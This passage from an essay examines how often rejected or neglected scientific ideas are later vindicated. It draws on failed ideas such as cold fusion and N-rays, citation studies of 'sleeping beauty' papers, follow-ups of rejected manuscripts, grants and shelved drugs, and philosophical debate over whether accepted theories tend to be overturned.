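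| Cold fusion | A leading electrochemist | 320 publications in 1990 | Far too few neutrons; no heat that others could reliably repeat |

Neither their supporters' credentials nor early enthusiasm would have distinguished these ideas from the successful ones. Fleischmann was far more eminent in 1989 than Barry Marshall was when he began to study ulcers. Thousands of scientists took an interest in cold fusion within weeks, while Katalin Karikó's 2005 paper on messenger RNA attracted little notice.

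Confirmations by other scientists did not distinguish the rejected ideas from the vindicated ones either. Some scientists reported confirming N-rays, polywater and cold fusion, and in October 1989 the co-chairs of a workshop on cold fusion told *The New York Times* that errors could not explain the results they had seen. But many of these confirmations were not independent tests. Everyone who reported seeing N-rays relied on the same kind of visual judgment in the dark, and polywater was always made in the same kind of tube.

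The clearest difference between the rejected and successful ideas was whether the effect survived when someone removed a suspected source of error. N-rays disappeared once observers no longer knew when to expect them, and the case for polywater collapsed once chemists analysed what was in the tubes. In the successful cases, antibiotics still kept ulcers from returning when doctors left out the bismuth, and quasicrystals still showed their forbidden symmetry under X-rays. Phlogiston fits this pattern only loosely, because burning and roasting were real and only their explanation was wrong.

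This comparison is also biased, because these four ideas are among the most famous failures in science and attracted enough attention that somebody tested them properly. Most rejected ideas never get tests like Wood's or Rousseau's. Nobody ran the trial that John Lykoudis requested for his antibiotic pill, for example. Without such tests, a historian who wants to know how many of these ideas were right needs another kind of evidence.

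## What citation records show about delayed recognition

Some of that evidence comes from citation indexes, which are databases that list the papers in the journals they cover and the later papers that cite each one. Papers enter the list when they are published, before anyone knows how they will be received, and stay on it even if nobody ever cites them. A researcher can therefore take every paper from one year, find those that got almost no citations at first, and count how many became prominent later. Gary Smith recommended this procedure for business books.

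Gregor Mendel's work is the standard example of a neglected discovery. Mendel, a friar, worked out rules of heredity in the 1860s by crossing pea plants, but biologists took little notice until 1900. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, the Dutch research analyst Anthony van Raan (2004) reported that scientists under evaluation quite often claim that one of their papers will go unnoticed for a while because it is ahead of its time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome". The claim resembles the appeal to Galileo, but it invokes neglect instead of ridicule. Van Raan wanted data to answer it.

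Bibliometricians, who study publishing and citation statistically, call it delayed recognition when a paper receives few citations for years and then many. Van Raan named such papers sleeping beauties.

### Sixty papers out of 450,000

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Institute for Scientific Information and its Science Citation Index, spent years collecting examples of delayed recognition. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better Late Than Never?*, instead counted the citations up to 2000 for each of the roughly 450,000 papers in the index's 1980 edition.

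The team counted a paper as neglected if it had at most one citation by the end of 1982. At first, they counted it as highly cited if it had at least 100 citations by 2000, and 77 neglected papers did. But in a few journals the average paper received about that many, so some of the 77 had done no better than average for their journal. The team therefore changed the rule to at least 50 citations and at least ten times the journal's average, which left 60 papers. When they also required the neglect to last five years, with no more than two citations in that time, only 16 remained.

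Glänzel and Garfield (2004) brought the result to a wider audience in their short article *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*. They concluded that delayed recognition happens but is very rare, at 60 papers out of 450,000, or 1.3 per 10,000. They describe the neglect as lasting five years, although the 60 papers come from the three-year rule.

The figure of 1.3 per 10,000 is a share of all papers, including those cited soon after publication. An author whose paper is neglected would want to know the chance that such a paper revives. Glänzel and colleagues do not state this chance, but their figures set an upper limit. By the end of 1982, 60% of the papers had at least one citation, so about 180,000 had none. Papers with exactly one citation also counted as neglected, so the true total was larger. The chance of revival was therefore at most 60 in 180,000, or 1 in 3,000. This limit is two and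 a half times the published figure but still very small.

Neglected papers also rarely met a much easier standard, which was to have more than 15 citations by 2000. Of the 1980 papers that nobody had cited in the first five years, 0.3% met it, compared with a quarter of all the 1980 papers.

Some of the 60 papers reported real discoveries but were rarely cited for years. One explained why gallium nitride, a semiconductor, gives off yellow light. Hardly anyone cited it until 1992, when research on the material was growing quickly, and then it received 20 to 30 citations a year. Another gave an equation for how soil holds water. It had no citations by the end of 1982 and 1,151 by 2000. At least one of the 60, a statistics paper, only seemed neglected. Psychologists had been citing it heavily since 1981, but mostly in journals that the science index did not cover.

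Glänzel and Garfield also claimed that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Their evidence for this is weaker because they measured significance by citations, so they would not have counted a brilliant paper that nobody ever noticed as significant.

### Longer and deeper neglect

Van Raan varied the length and depth of neglect to see how each affected the number of revivals. Of about a million papers published in 1988, he found 41 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received 21 to 30 in the next four. Another seven did better still. Across all the periods he tried, the number of sleeping beauties (N) roughly followed a formula:

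N ∝ s<sup>−2.7</sup> × c<sub>s</sub><sup>2.5</sup> × c<sub>w</sub><sup>−6.6</sup>

Here s is the length of the neglect in years, c<sub>s</sub> is the number of citations during it, and c<sub>w</sub> is the number in the four years afterwards. Revivals after twice as many years of neglect are about 15% as common (2<sup>−2.7</sup>), and revivals with twice as many citations afterwards are about 1% as common.

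The formula counts revived papers, so it doesn't give the chance that a neglected one will revive. Estimating that chance also requires counting the papers that stayed neglected. Van Raan (2015) did this for physics papers published from 1980 onwards in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, and van Raan and Winnink (2019) did it for medicine in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*. Both studies excluded self-citations.

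| Field | Early neglect | Later citations needed | Revived, out of all neglected | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | None for 5 years | 5 a year for 2 years | 52 of 989,205 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Physics | None for 10 years | 5 a year for 2 years | 3 of 555,276 | 1 in 185,000 |
| Physics | At most 1 a year for 5 years | 5 a year for 2 years | 3,994 of 2,409,619 | 1 in 600 |
| Physics | At most 1 a year for 10 years | 5 a year for 2 years | 871 of 1,817,650 | 1 in 2,100 |
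| Medicine | At most 1 a year for 5 years | 5 a year for 5 years | 5,247 of 4,286,654 | 1 in 800 |

A physics paper with no citations for ten years was about a tenth as likely to revive as one with none for five. The number of citations during the quiet period mattered even more than its length. Over five years, a group that included papers with an occasional citation revived about thirty times as often as papers with none. A few early readers may keep a paper from being forgotten, or papers that attract a few readers may be better to begin with, and citation counts alone cannot separate these explanations.

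Papers may also have become less likely to recover from long neglect. Among medical papers from 1980 to 1984, van Raan and Winnink found 291 that revived after five years of few citations and 75 that revived after ten. Among papers from 1998 to 2002, they found 1,568 and 194, so the ten-year group fell from about a quarter of the size of the five-year group to about an eighth.

The most extreme case in van Raan's first study was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity. Nobody else cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in four. Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, came across the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper. Van Raan thinks it probably helped that they worked at the institute in Santa Barbara where Romans had written it. Experiments have not confirmed string theory,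 so the paper's revival is little evidence that it describes nature.

### The beauty coefficient

All these counts depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B. The score is higher the longer a paper goes without citations and the more sharply its citations then rise.

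To calculate B, plot a paper's citations in each year against its age. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For every year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line, and divide the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of these numbers:

B = Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) ÷ max(1, c<sub>t</sub>)

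where c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations at age t and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the height of the line. Dividing by the actual citations means that early attention lowers the score.

Suppose a paper gets no citations from age 0 to age 9 and then 20 at age 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps from age 0 to age 9 are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each is divided by 1, and the gap at age 10 is zero, so B = 90. A paper that gets 0, 10 and then 20 citations in successive years stays on its line and has B = 0. If a paper gets most of its citations early, its curve runs above the line and B is negative.

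Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences, some more than a century old. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002. Most papers had low scores, but the scores ran continuously from low to high, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers.

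About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two. It attracted little notice for almost thirty years, until network scientists began using his data to test methods for finding communities in networks.

*Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) found that the most interdisciplinary tenth of papers from the 1970s were 25% more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth. This difference is not much help in choosing which forgotten papers to read. If an ordinary neglected paper has a 1 in 3,000 chance of becoming a sleeping beauty, a 25% advantage would raise it to 1 in 2,400.

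Papers with delayed recognition did not typically come from outsiders. The fifteen papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition include one by Albert Einstein and two colleagues, one by the eminent statistician Karl Pearson, and one by the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir. Ke and colleagues suggest that a topic can fail to catch on even when well-known scientists introduce it.

### "Rare" and "not exceptional"

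Glänzel and Garfield called delayed recognition rare, while Ke and colleagues concluded that it is "not exceptional". Both can be true because they rest on different definitions. Glänzel's team counted the papers that crossed two demanding thresholds. Ke's team rejected thresholds and showed that extreme cases are the far end of a continuous range. Very tall people are similarly rare, even though no gap in height separates them from everyone else. Van Raan had already described a continuous range in 2004. He estimated that looser definitions would yield 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year, which he still considered few among a million papers.

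A continuous score gives no overall rate of delayed recognition. Ke's team also left out all papers that had never been cited, about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. That was reasonable for their purpose, because a paper with no citations has no history to score. But many of those papers were neglected and never revived, so nobody can use the remaining 22 million to calculate how often neglected papers revive. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses essentially the same measure and also limits it to papers cited at least once.

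Later publications have drawn a rate of delayed recognition from the 2015 study by Ke and colleagues, which does not state one. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) puts van Raan's estimate at about 0.01% of papers and says that the 2015 study raised it "at least 100-fold", which would make it at least 1%. That figure may come from the study's comparison of the top 1% of papers with the rest. But a top 1% contains 1% of papers by definition, so its size does not show how common delayed recognition is. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) used the top 0.1% of the same scores and described the result as ten times what Glänzel and Garfield had suggested. The 2015 study thus appears to support either a tenfold or a hundredfold increase, depending on the cutoff.

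A score in the top 1% isn't especially impressive either. The top 1% starts at about B = 33, and a paper with no citations for ten years and then eight in a single year would score 36. Glänzel's team would have required at least 50 citations.

Early press coverage may have encouraged the larger estimates. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* said that late-blooming research "turns out to be common". Cressey's (2015) news report for *Nature*, *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades*, quoted the information scientist Dashun Wang, whose model for predicting citations failed for about 6.5% of papers. Wang said that sleeping beauties were less rare than researchers had thought and that their share might be "well within" that 6.5%, which makes the figure an upper limit rather than an estimate. In the same report, Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, warned scientists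 not to expect much, guessing that a paper with no citations after ten years would never get any.

Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition depends on the definition, as Garfield's own 1980 essay on the subject shows. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) traced the essay's citations. Other researchers cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years, then 20 times from 2007 to 2010, an average of five a year. This makes it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's rules but not by Garfield's. Garfield counted authors' citations of their own work, and he had cited the essay too often himself for it to qualify. His rules also required a tenfold increase in citations by the twentieth year, and the essay never came near that.

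### Attention is not truth

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is correct. Ackermann counted hundreds of publications each on polywater and cold fusion, neither of which was real. A late burst of citations doesn't prove a paper right either. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Their paper is among the top fifteen sleeping beauties, but Works in Progress points out that experiments in the early 1980s agreed with quantum mechanics and contradicted the hidden variables that Einstein favoured. Citations rose sharply after those experiments because physicists could finally test the question the paper had raised.

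That paper had never been obscure, since it started a long debate between Einstein and Niels Bohr. Other papers that seemed neglected had introduced methods in constant use. Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what became principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with many variables. Researchers used the method for most of the twentieth century but seldom cited Pearson until about 2002. The same happened with a widely used statistical test that Ronald Fisher published in 1922. Researchers can stop citing the source of a method once it becomes familiar.

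Luck may produce some late bursts too. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose their citations at random, and some of the simulated papers go unnoticed for ten years before becoming popular. To test how much chance could explain, Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping each paper's total. The highest score in the shuffled data was about 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. They also tried a model in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have, but it too fell well short of the real data. These kinds of luck could therefore explain mild cases but not extreme ones.

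Even a perfect measure of revival would not show what share of neglected papers were right. Many uncited papers are probably correct but report small results that nobody needed. The counts may also miss revived ideas, because a later scientist can make the same discovery independently and never cite the earlier paper. Glänzel's team also followed the 1980 papers for only 21 years, which would not have been long enough to detect the revival of Mendel's work.

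Most famous dissenters are a different kind of case from the papers with the highest beauty coefficients, which largely report methods and measurements. One such paper, from 1958, gives a recipe for graphite oxide that became useful when physicists began studying graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Chemists had neglected the recipe, not refuted it, so its revival does not support the case for refuted ideas.

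A 1911 paper by the American pathologist Peyton Rous is one sleeper that does resemble the stories of vindication. Rous ground up a tumour from a chicken, filtered out the cells and bacteria, and injected what was left into healthy chickens, which developed cancer. Something smaller than a bacterium had to be responsible, but he could not isolate it. According to Works in Progress, scientists did not recognise the paper's importance until after 1951, when others isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. Rous received the Nobel Prize in 1966, which was 55 years after he published.

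Rous had a published paper that later scientists could find and cite. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected John Lykoudis's manuscript on ulcers, so the manuscript left no citation record. Citation indexes also omit failed grant applications and experiments that nobody wrote up. Tracing ideas that were stopped before publication therefore requires the files of the journals, funders and companies that stopped them.

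## What happened to rejected papers and shelved drugs

Journals, funders and drug companies keep records of what they turn down, but they rarely share them. A few researchers have gained access and used the records to follow rejected work from the day it was turned down. Epidemiologists call a group followed this way a cohort.

To study a cohort of rejected ideas, a researcher needs a complete list made at the moment of rejection and a definition of success set before looking at the outcomes, because a definition chosen later can be stretched to fit whichever ideas did well. The researcher then follows every idea for a stated time and, at the end, counts undecided ideas separately from failed ones.

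The measured share of rejected ideas that later revive can change several-fold with the length of the follow-up. Suppose experts reject 1,000 ideas in one year and 30 eventually revive: 5 within five years, 10 more by year 20, and the last 15 by year 50. A researcher would find a revival rate of 0.5% after five years, 1.5% after twenty, and 3% after fifty. Geologists took about 55 years to accept continental drift, so even a fifty-year study of ideas from 1912 would have missed it.

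Mixing old and recent rejections causes the same error less obviously. For example, 15 of the first 1,000 ideas might have revived in the twenty years since experts rejected them. In a second group of 1,000, which experts rejected only five years ago and which is reviving at the same pace, 5 would have revived. The combined rate is 1% (20 of 2,000), which is too low for a twenty-year rate because half of the ideas have had only five years to revive.

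Medical researchers avoid this error by calculating the chance for each period using only the cases they watched throughout it. In the first five years, 10 of the 2,000 ideas revived, so 99.5% did not. In the next fifteen years, 10 of the older group's remaining 995 ideas revived, so about 99% did not. Multiplying the two gives 98.5%, so 1.5% of ideas revive within twenty years, which is the correct figure. No calculation can recover revivals after year 20, because nobody has watched any of these ideas for longer.

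### A thousand manuscripts at three medical journals

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (now *The BMJ*) and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). Editors rejected 722 of the 946 without sending them to referees (desk rejection).

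Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, or 80%. The other 189 either disappeared or changed so much that the team could not match them to a published paper. Siler and colleagues counted 808 published articles in total, 11 fewer than 62 plus 757, perhaps because some authors tried more than one of the three journals.

The team measured success by citations. On average, accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and rejected papers that had reached referees received more than those the editors had rejected without review. Yet the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

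Both results can be true because the journals rejected about 15 manuscripts for every one they accepted. Suppose a fifth of accepted manuscripts and a twentieth of rejected ones become highly cited. An accepted manuscript would then be four times as likely to be highly cited, but only about 12 of the 62 accepted manuscripts would be, compared with about 47 of the 946 rejected ones.

A lottery that picked 62 of the 808 published papers at random would have missed all 14 of the most cited papers about a third of the time, so the journals' failure to accept any of them is less damning than it sounds. The cutoff of 14 also makes the journals look worse than they were, because they accepted the 15th most cited paper, as Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?*, a review of this research. A lottery would pick about one of the top 15 on average, so the journals did about as well as chance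 with these papers. The editors could generally tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but they showed no sign of being able to pick out the few that would be cited most.

Siler and colleagues suggest that selective journals may be more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work. Bloom, then executive editor of *The BMJ*, offers a less troubling explanation in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). She argues that people who blame peer review for rejections confuse two judgements. Referees assess whether the researchers did the work properly and whether the results support the conclusions. Editors also decide whether a paper is interesting or important enough for their readers. Editors at *The BMJ* look for papers that could affect how doctors treat patients and do not try to predict citations.

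Bloom had her own journal to defend, but the distinction is sound, and it matters to anyone who cites these rejections as evidence that experts dismiss the truth. An editor who desk-rejects a paper may still think it is correct. Somebody would have to read the 14 papers and their rejection letters to find out whether the journals had turned away unconventional ideas, because citation counts can't show that.

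The rejections also did little lasting harm to the most successful papers. According to Clancy, every highly cited paper that the three journals rejected appeared elsewhere within 500 days of its original submission.

Manuscripts rejected by other journals have also usually been published elsewhere. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* describes a study of 500 manuscripts submitted to a radiation oncology journal from 2010 to 2012. By July 2014, other medical journals had published 71.7% of those the journal rejected. The final share was probably higher, because the latest manuscripts had been submitted less than two years earlier.

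### How much a rejection lowers the odds

Comparing accepted and rejected papers by their citations makes the editors' choices look better than they were. Scientists read and cite prominent journals more than obscure ones, so acceptance itself brings citations.

Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, followed about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals up to the end of 2013. Economists often post drafts online, and Google Scholar counts citations to drafts as well as published papers, so they could include papers that no journal ever printed. Papers that editors rejected after review received roughly 80% more citations than papers they rejected without review. Neither group gained the journal's prestige, so editors had evidently learned something about the papers from a quick first reading.

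Card and DellaVigna also checked whether the process favoured established researchers. Among papers with similar referee ratings, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Referees were therefore stricter with prolific authors, and editors corrected only a small part of the difference. The economists they surveyed did not think that famous authors get more citations than they deserve, which could otherwise have explained the gap. At these journals, newcomers seem to have had a slight advantage over established authors whose papers were equally good. This does not show how the journals treated dissenters, since most newcomers presumably wrote conventional papers.

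Card and DellaVigna counted citations in 2015, when the latest papers had been available for only about two years. They therefore compared each paper with others submitted to the same journal in the same year. This makes the averages fair, but a count taken so early cannot show how many rejected papers will become important decades later.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) estimates how strongly a rejection counts against a paper in ecology. It uses an author survey that asked where 10,580 published papers had first been submitted and what had happened to them. A paper counted as high-impact if its citations would have put it in the top tenth at the journal considering it. At the average journal, editors were 23% as likely to desk-reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one.

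Desk rejection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.23, close to the 0.25 in the invented example of how experts judge ideas. If a submission begins with a 10% chance of becoming a high-impact paper, a desk rejection lowers that to about 2.5%. Rejection after review is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.41, and lowers the chance to about 4.4%.

Few rejections looked like obvious mistakes in hindsight. Of the rejected papers that were later published in a less prominent journal, 3.8% received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

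But Paine and Fox contacted only authors who had eventually published in an indexed journal, and only 24% of those replied. Their data therefore leave out manuscripts that were never published. This gap shows in the rejection rates calculated from authors' replies, which were only 58% to 71% of the actual rates at five journals that could supply their own figures. If the missing manuscripts were mostly weak, as Paine and Fox think plausible, the true share of rejected papers that later did well is lower than 3.8%.

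### Grants, where a refusal can stop the work

Research described in a rejected grant proposal may never happen, which makes rejected proposals better evidence about lost ideas than rejected manuscripts, but also much harder to study. A manuscript describes finished research that its author can immediately send to another journal.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 100,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. According to Clancy, projects with better scores from reviewers produced more papers, citations and patents, even when the applicants had similar records. But the scores were only a rough guide. A proposal with the top score was about twice as likely to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1% as a proposal at the 10th percentile.

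Every project in that study had received a grant. Li and Agha left out rejected proposals because money helps scientists produce papers, so a comparison could not have separated the quality of the idea from the effect of the grant. Their results show that reviewers had some success in ranking funded proposals, but they don't cover rejected ones, such as Katalin Karikó's failed applications.

Better evidence on that question comes from the 2009 US stimulus bill. The NIH used $1.7 billion of the stimulus money for projects it would not normally have funded. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), whose study Clancy also describes, compared these projects with projects that had won grants in the usual way. The usual projects produced 13% more publications. They also had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most cited 5% of publications from these grants, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects.

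Once funded, proposals that would otherwise have been turned down were therefore more than half as likely as regularly funded ones to lead to a top paper. This is good evidence that reviewers reject some valuable work, and it is better than any collection of anecdotes because it includes the stimulus projects that led nowhere. However, it probably overstates the quality of rejected proposals as a whole. The NIH had no reason to spend the extra money on the worst of them, so the comparison provides little evidence about proposals that reviewers thought hopeless.

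### A large new data set that stops at the decision

*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, July 2026) analyzed 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. According to CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026), *Science* accepted 6.1% of submissions and rejected about 83% without review, while *Science Advances* accepted 10.5% and rejected nearly 75% without review.

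The journals accepted 11.6% of manuscripts whose corresponding authors worked at the most prestigious institutions, and 3.4% when they worked at the least prestigious. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be accepted as papers with five or fewer. Papers by authors in China were less than a third as likely to be accepted as papers by authors in the United States or Canada.

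These gaps could mean that good work by outsiders is going unrecognised. They could also mean that large teams at rich universities do better research, or send their manuscripts to suitable journals more often. The researchers could not judge the quality of the manuscripts, and Aaron Clauset, the study's senior author and a deputy editor at *Science Advances*, warned against drawing causal conclusions from the results. Editors may still give prestigious authors the benefit of the doubt. According to the University of Vermont, authors from elite institutions were more likely to get past the editors, but their papers were also rejected more often after referees had read them.

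This analysis follows each manuscript only as far as the journal's decision, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how often rejected work succeeds. They would first have to trace roughly 100,000 rejected manuscripts, which is difficult with the published data because the team removed identifying details. The set of 1,008 medical manuscripts is far smaller but more informative about whether rejected work is later revived.

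### Drugs that companies had shelved

A shelved drug has two advantages for this kind of study. The company stopped developing it on a particular date, and a clinical trial can show fairly clearly whether it works.

In May 2012 the NIH began a programme, run by its National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), that let academic researchers test drugs that companies had shelved against new diseases. According to NCATS's *FAQ About Therapeutics Discovery*, the original compounds had all reached human studies, but the companies had not pursued them for the use first intended. Companies offered 58 compounds in the first round, and 160 groups applied to test them. GEN's *NCATS Awards $12.7M for Nine Drug Repurposing Projects* reported that NCATS chose nine projects, which used seven of the compounds and shared $12.7 million.

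The programme eventually supported 16 projects. Wegner, Mount and Colvis (2022), in *A public–private collaboration model for clinical innovation*, describe what had become of them after ten years:

| Status in March 2022 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Stopped because the drug did not work in animals | 4 |
| Stopped early in patients because a second drug was unsafe | 1 |
| Finished testing in patients or volunteers | 8 |
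| Still active | 2 |
| Not accounted for | 1 |
| Total | 16 |

Wegner and colleagues single out two of the drugs as promising. One, from Pfizer, may help with the memory and thinking problems that schizophrenia causes. The other, ataciguat, may treat a narrowing of the heart's aortic valve that doctors can otherwise correct only with surgery. Ataciguat was the only drug on its way to a phase III trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. Wegner and colleagues report no approvals, and they would surely have mentioned one, since they were involved in running the programme. They also acknowledge that the programme's drugs did no better than usual in phase II, the middle stage, where most new drugs fail.

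Several projects were presented as successes for reasons that had little to do with whether the drug worked. In one schizophrenia trial, only 3% of patients dropped out, compared with a typical 20% to 40%. Another project tested a painkiller against Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. Neither that drug nor a similar one worked, but the researcher's contact with a company led it to share thousands of other compounds. These are real benefits, but a funder who wanted revived drugs would not count them as successes.

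One of the 16 projects, or 6%, had therefore led to a phase III trial. The two active projects could still raise that to 3 in 16, or 19%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval around 1 in 16 runs from about 0.2% to 30%.

Even 6% is probably too high for shelved drugs in general, because the programme tested only promising candidates. At one large company, a team went through more than 450 compounds and found only 22 suitable for the programme. Academic researchers then proposed uses for the compounds they liked best, and reviewers chose among the proposals. Nobody tested the compounds left over, so they count as neither successes nor failures.

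Wider surveys of drug repurposing, as this work is called, can't replace a cohort with known results. *Repurposed Medicines* counted 528 attempts in clinical trial registries. Researchers had finished 142 of them (26.9%) and were still working on 293 (55.5%). The other 93 (17.6%) had stopped or had an unknown status. A finished trial may have shown that the drug didn't work, so these figures don't give a success rate. Counting the ongoing attempts as failures would also repeat the follow-up error for more than half of the sample.

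Another common figure is the share of licensed drugs that were repurposed. *Drug Repurposing for Rare Diseases* puts this at 19% (13 of 68) for the rare-disease drugs that European regulators licensed from 2016 to 2020. This share leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attempt to repurpose a drug will succeed.

The famous rescues are even less informative. Researchers developed azidothymidine (AZT) as a cancer drug in the 1960s and dropped it because it did not work. *siRNA Genome Screening Approaches to Therapeutic Drug Repositioning* recounts that it later became the first approved drug against HIV, only two years after laboratory tests showed that it acted on the virus. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, returned decades later as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer. People who promote repurposing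 often tell these two stories, and both drugs are survivors in the same sense as Wegener and Semmelweis.

### One journal is not the whole of science

If publication elsewhere counts as a revival, 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected were revived. That rate gives little reason to expect the same for an unpopular theory. A paper that *The Lancet* turns down can go to another journal, which has different editors and is usually less selective, but if most specialists think a theory is wrong, much the same specialists will judge it wherever its author sends it.

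Most of the rejected manuscripts probably didn't contradict anyone. A leading journal can reject a competent study of a minor treatment just because it is too narrow, and the study can later find readers without anyone having to change their mind.

Unfunded grant proposals are somewhat more like rejected theories, because the work may stop without money. But reviewers rank proposals against one another for a limited budget, so a sound proposal can miss out because others were better. The stimulus projects show that many such proposals were worth funding, but not that reviewers are often wrong when they believe an idea is false.

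The drug programme included compounds that companies had given up on, but it tested them for new purposes. When AZT proved useful against HIV, that did not vindicate the belief that it would treat cancer. By the standard of the central claim, repurposing a drug revives the molecule but not the original idea. Companies sometimes drop drugs for commercial reasons, such as a small market, so some shelved compounds had never failed a scientific test. The programme also accepted some compounds that companies were still developing.

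All these groups therefore met milder rejection than the kind dissenters complain about. In ecology, a single rejection cut the odds of later success to between a quarter and two-fifths of what they had been. A theory that many specialists have examined and opposed for years should usually fare worse, because more people have had the chance to find something good in it. How much worse depends on how independently they judged, since specialists who trained together and read the same textbooks can share the same mistake. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to sample whole theories, find out what experts thought of them at the time, and see how they turned out.

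## How often accepted theories are overturned

Philosophers have asked how often accepted theories fail. An outsider who contradicts an accepted view can be right only if that view is wrong. Wegener, for instance, could be vindicated only if geologists gave up the belief that continents stay in place. So if each outsider in a group opposes a different accepted view, the share of outsiders who prove right cannot be larger than the share of those views that prove wrong.

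This limit applies only to outsiders who contradict an accepted theory. Katalin Karikó did not have to overturn one, because few experts thought her goal was impossible. For outsiders who do, the true success rate may be far below the limit, because overturning an accepted view does not show which of its rivals is right. If 15% of the accepted views in a field are overturned, and each has five challengers who contradict one another, the average challenger has at most a 3% chance of being right. All five may also be wrong. After Eduard Suess's theory of a shrinking Earth lost support, many American geologists turned to sunken land bridges rather than continental drift.

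A theory may be unlikely to be correct even after all its rivals have failed. Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* illustrates this with an urn of 100 balls, each standing for a possible theory. The one red ball is the correct theory, and each white ball drawn is a theory that failed. There is a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before the drawing started, just as scientists may not have thought of the correct theory yet. After 50 white balls, the chance that the red one is missing has risen to 18%, and after 99 it is 92%, which leaves the last theory only an 8% chance of being right. Ruhmkorff stresses that the result depends on the starting guess. If the chance of a leak had been 0.1%, the last theory would have a 91% chance of being right.

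### Laudan's list

The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's scientific theories are probably false because most theories accepted in the past turned out to be false. The worry dates back to at least 1893, when Leo Tolstoy complained that scientists astonish the world every year with discoveries they later admit were ridiculous mistakes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*).

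The best-known evidence is a list the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981 of about a dozen theories that had worked well for long periods before scientists discarded them. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether thought to carry light. Laudan suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities scientists still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities they have given up. If six out of seven successful theories are overturned, the upper limit on the rate of vindication is 86%, which is too high to be useful.

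Laudan did not get that ratio by counting theories. The philosophers Seungbae Park and Moti Mizrahi object that his hand-picked list is not a sample. He chose the theories because they had failed, so the list can't show how many others lasted. In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi compares relying on such a list to disputing the link between smoking and lung cancer by naming a few smokers who stayed healthy. People make the same mistake when they generalize from stories of vindicated outsiders. Some philosophers read Laudan's list more modestly, as a set of counterexamples to the idea that a successful theory must be true. A few cases are enough for that, but not for estimating how often successful theories turn out to be false.

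The theories on the list also all date from before the twentieth century. Park argues that far more theories come from the twentieth century, and that scientists still accept most of those. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but recent theories have also had less time to fail. A scientist in 1900 could have pointed out that most science was new and still accepted, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics transformed physics.

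Even if Laudan's ratio were right, it would do little to support outsiders' theories. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which 1 in 50 theories is true, and all true theories and 5% of false ones are successful. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones would succeed. Most successful theories would then be false, but a successful theory would still have a 29% chance of being true, compared with 2% for a new, untested one. Scientists would therefore still be right to prefer the successful theory.

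Many theories are also overturned only in part. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Einstein insisted that it include Newton's law of attraction as a special case. Someone who had rejected Newton's law outright in 1900 would not have been vindicated by the change.

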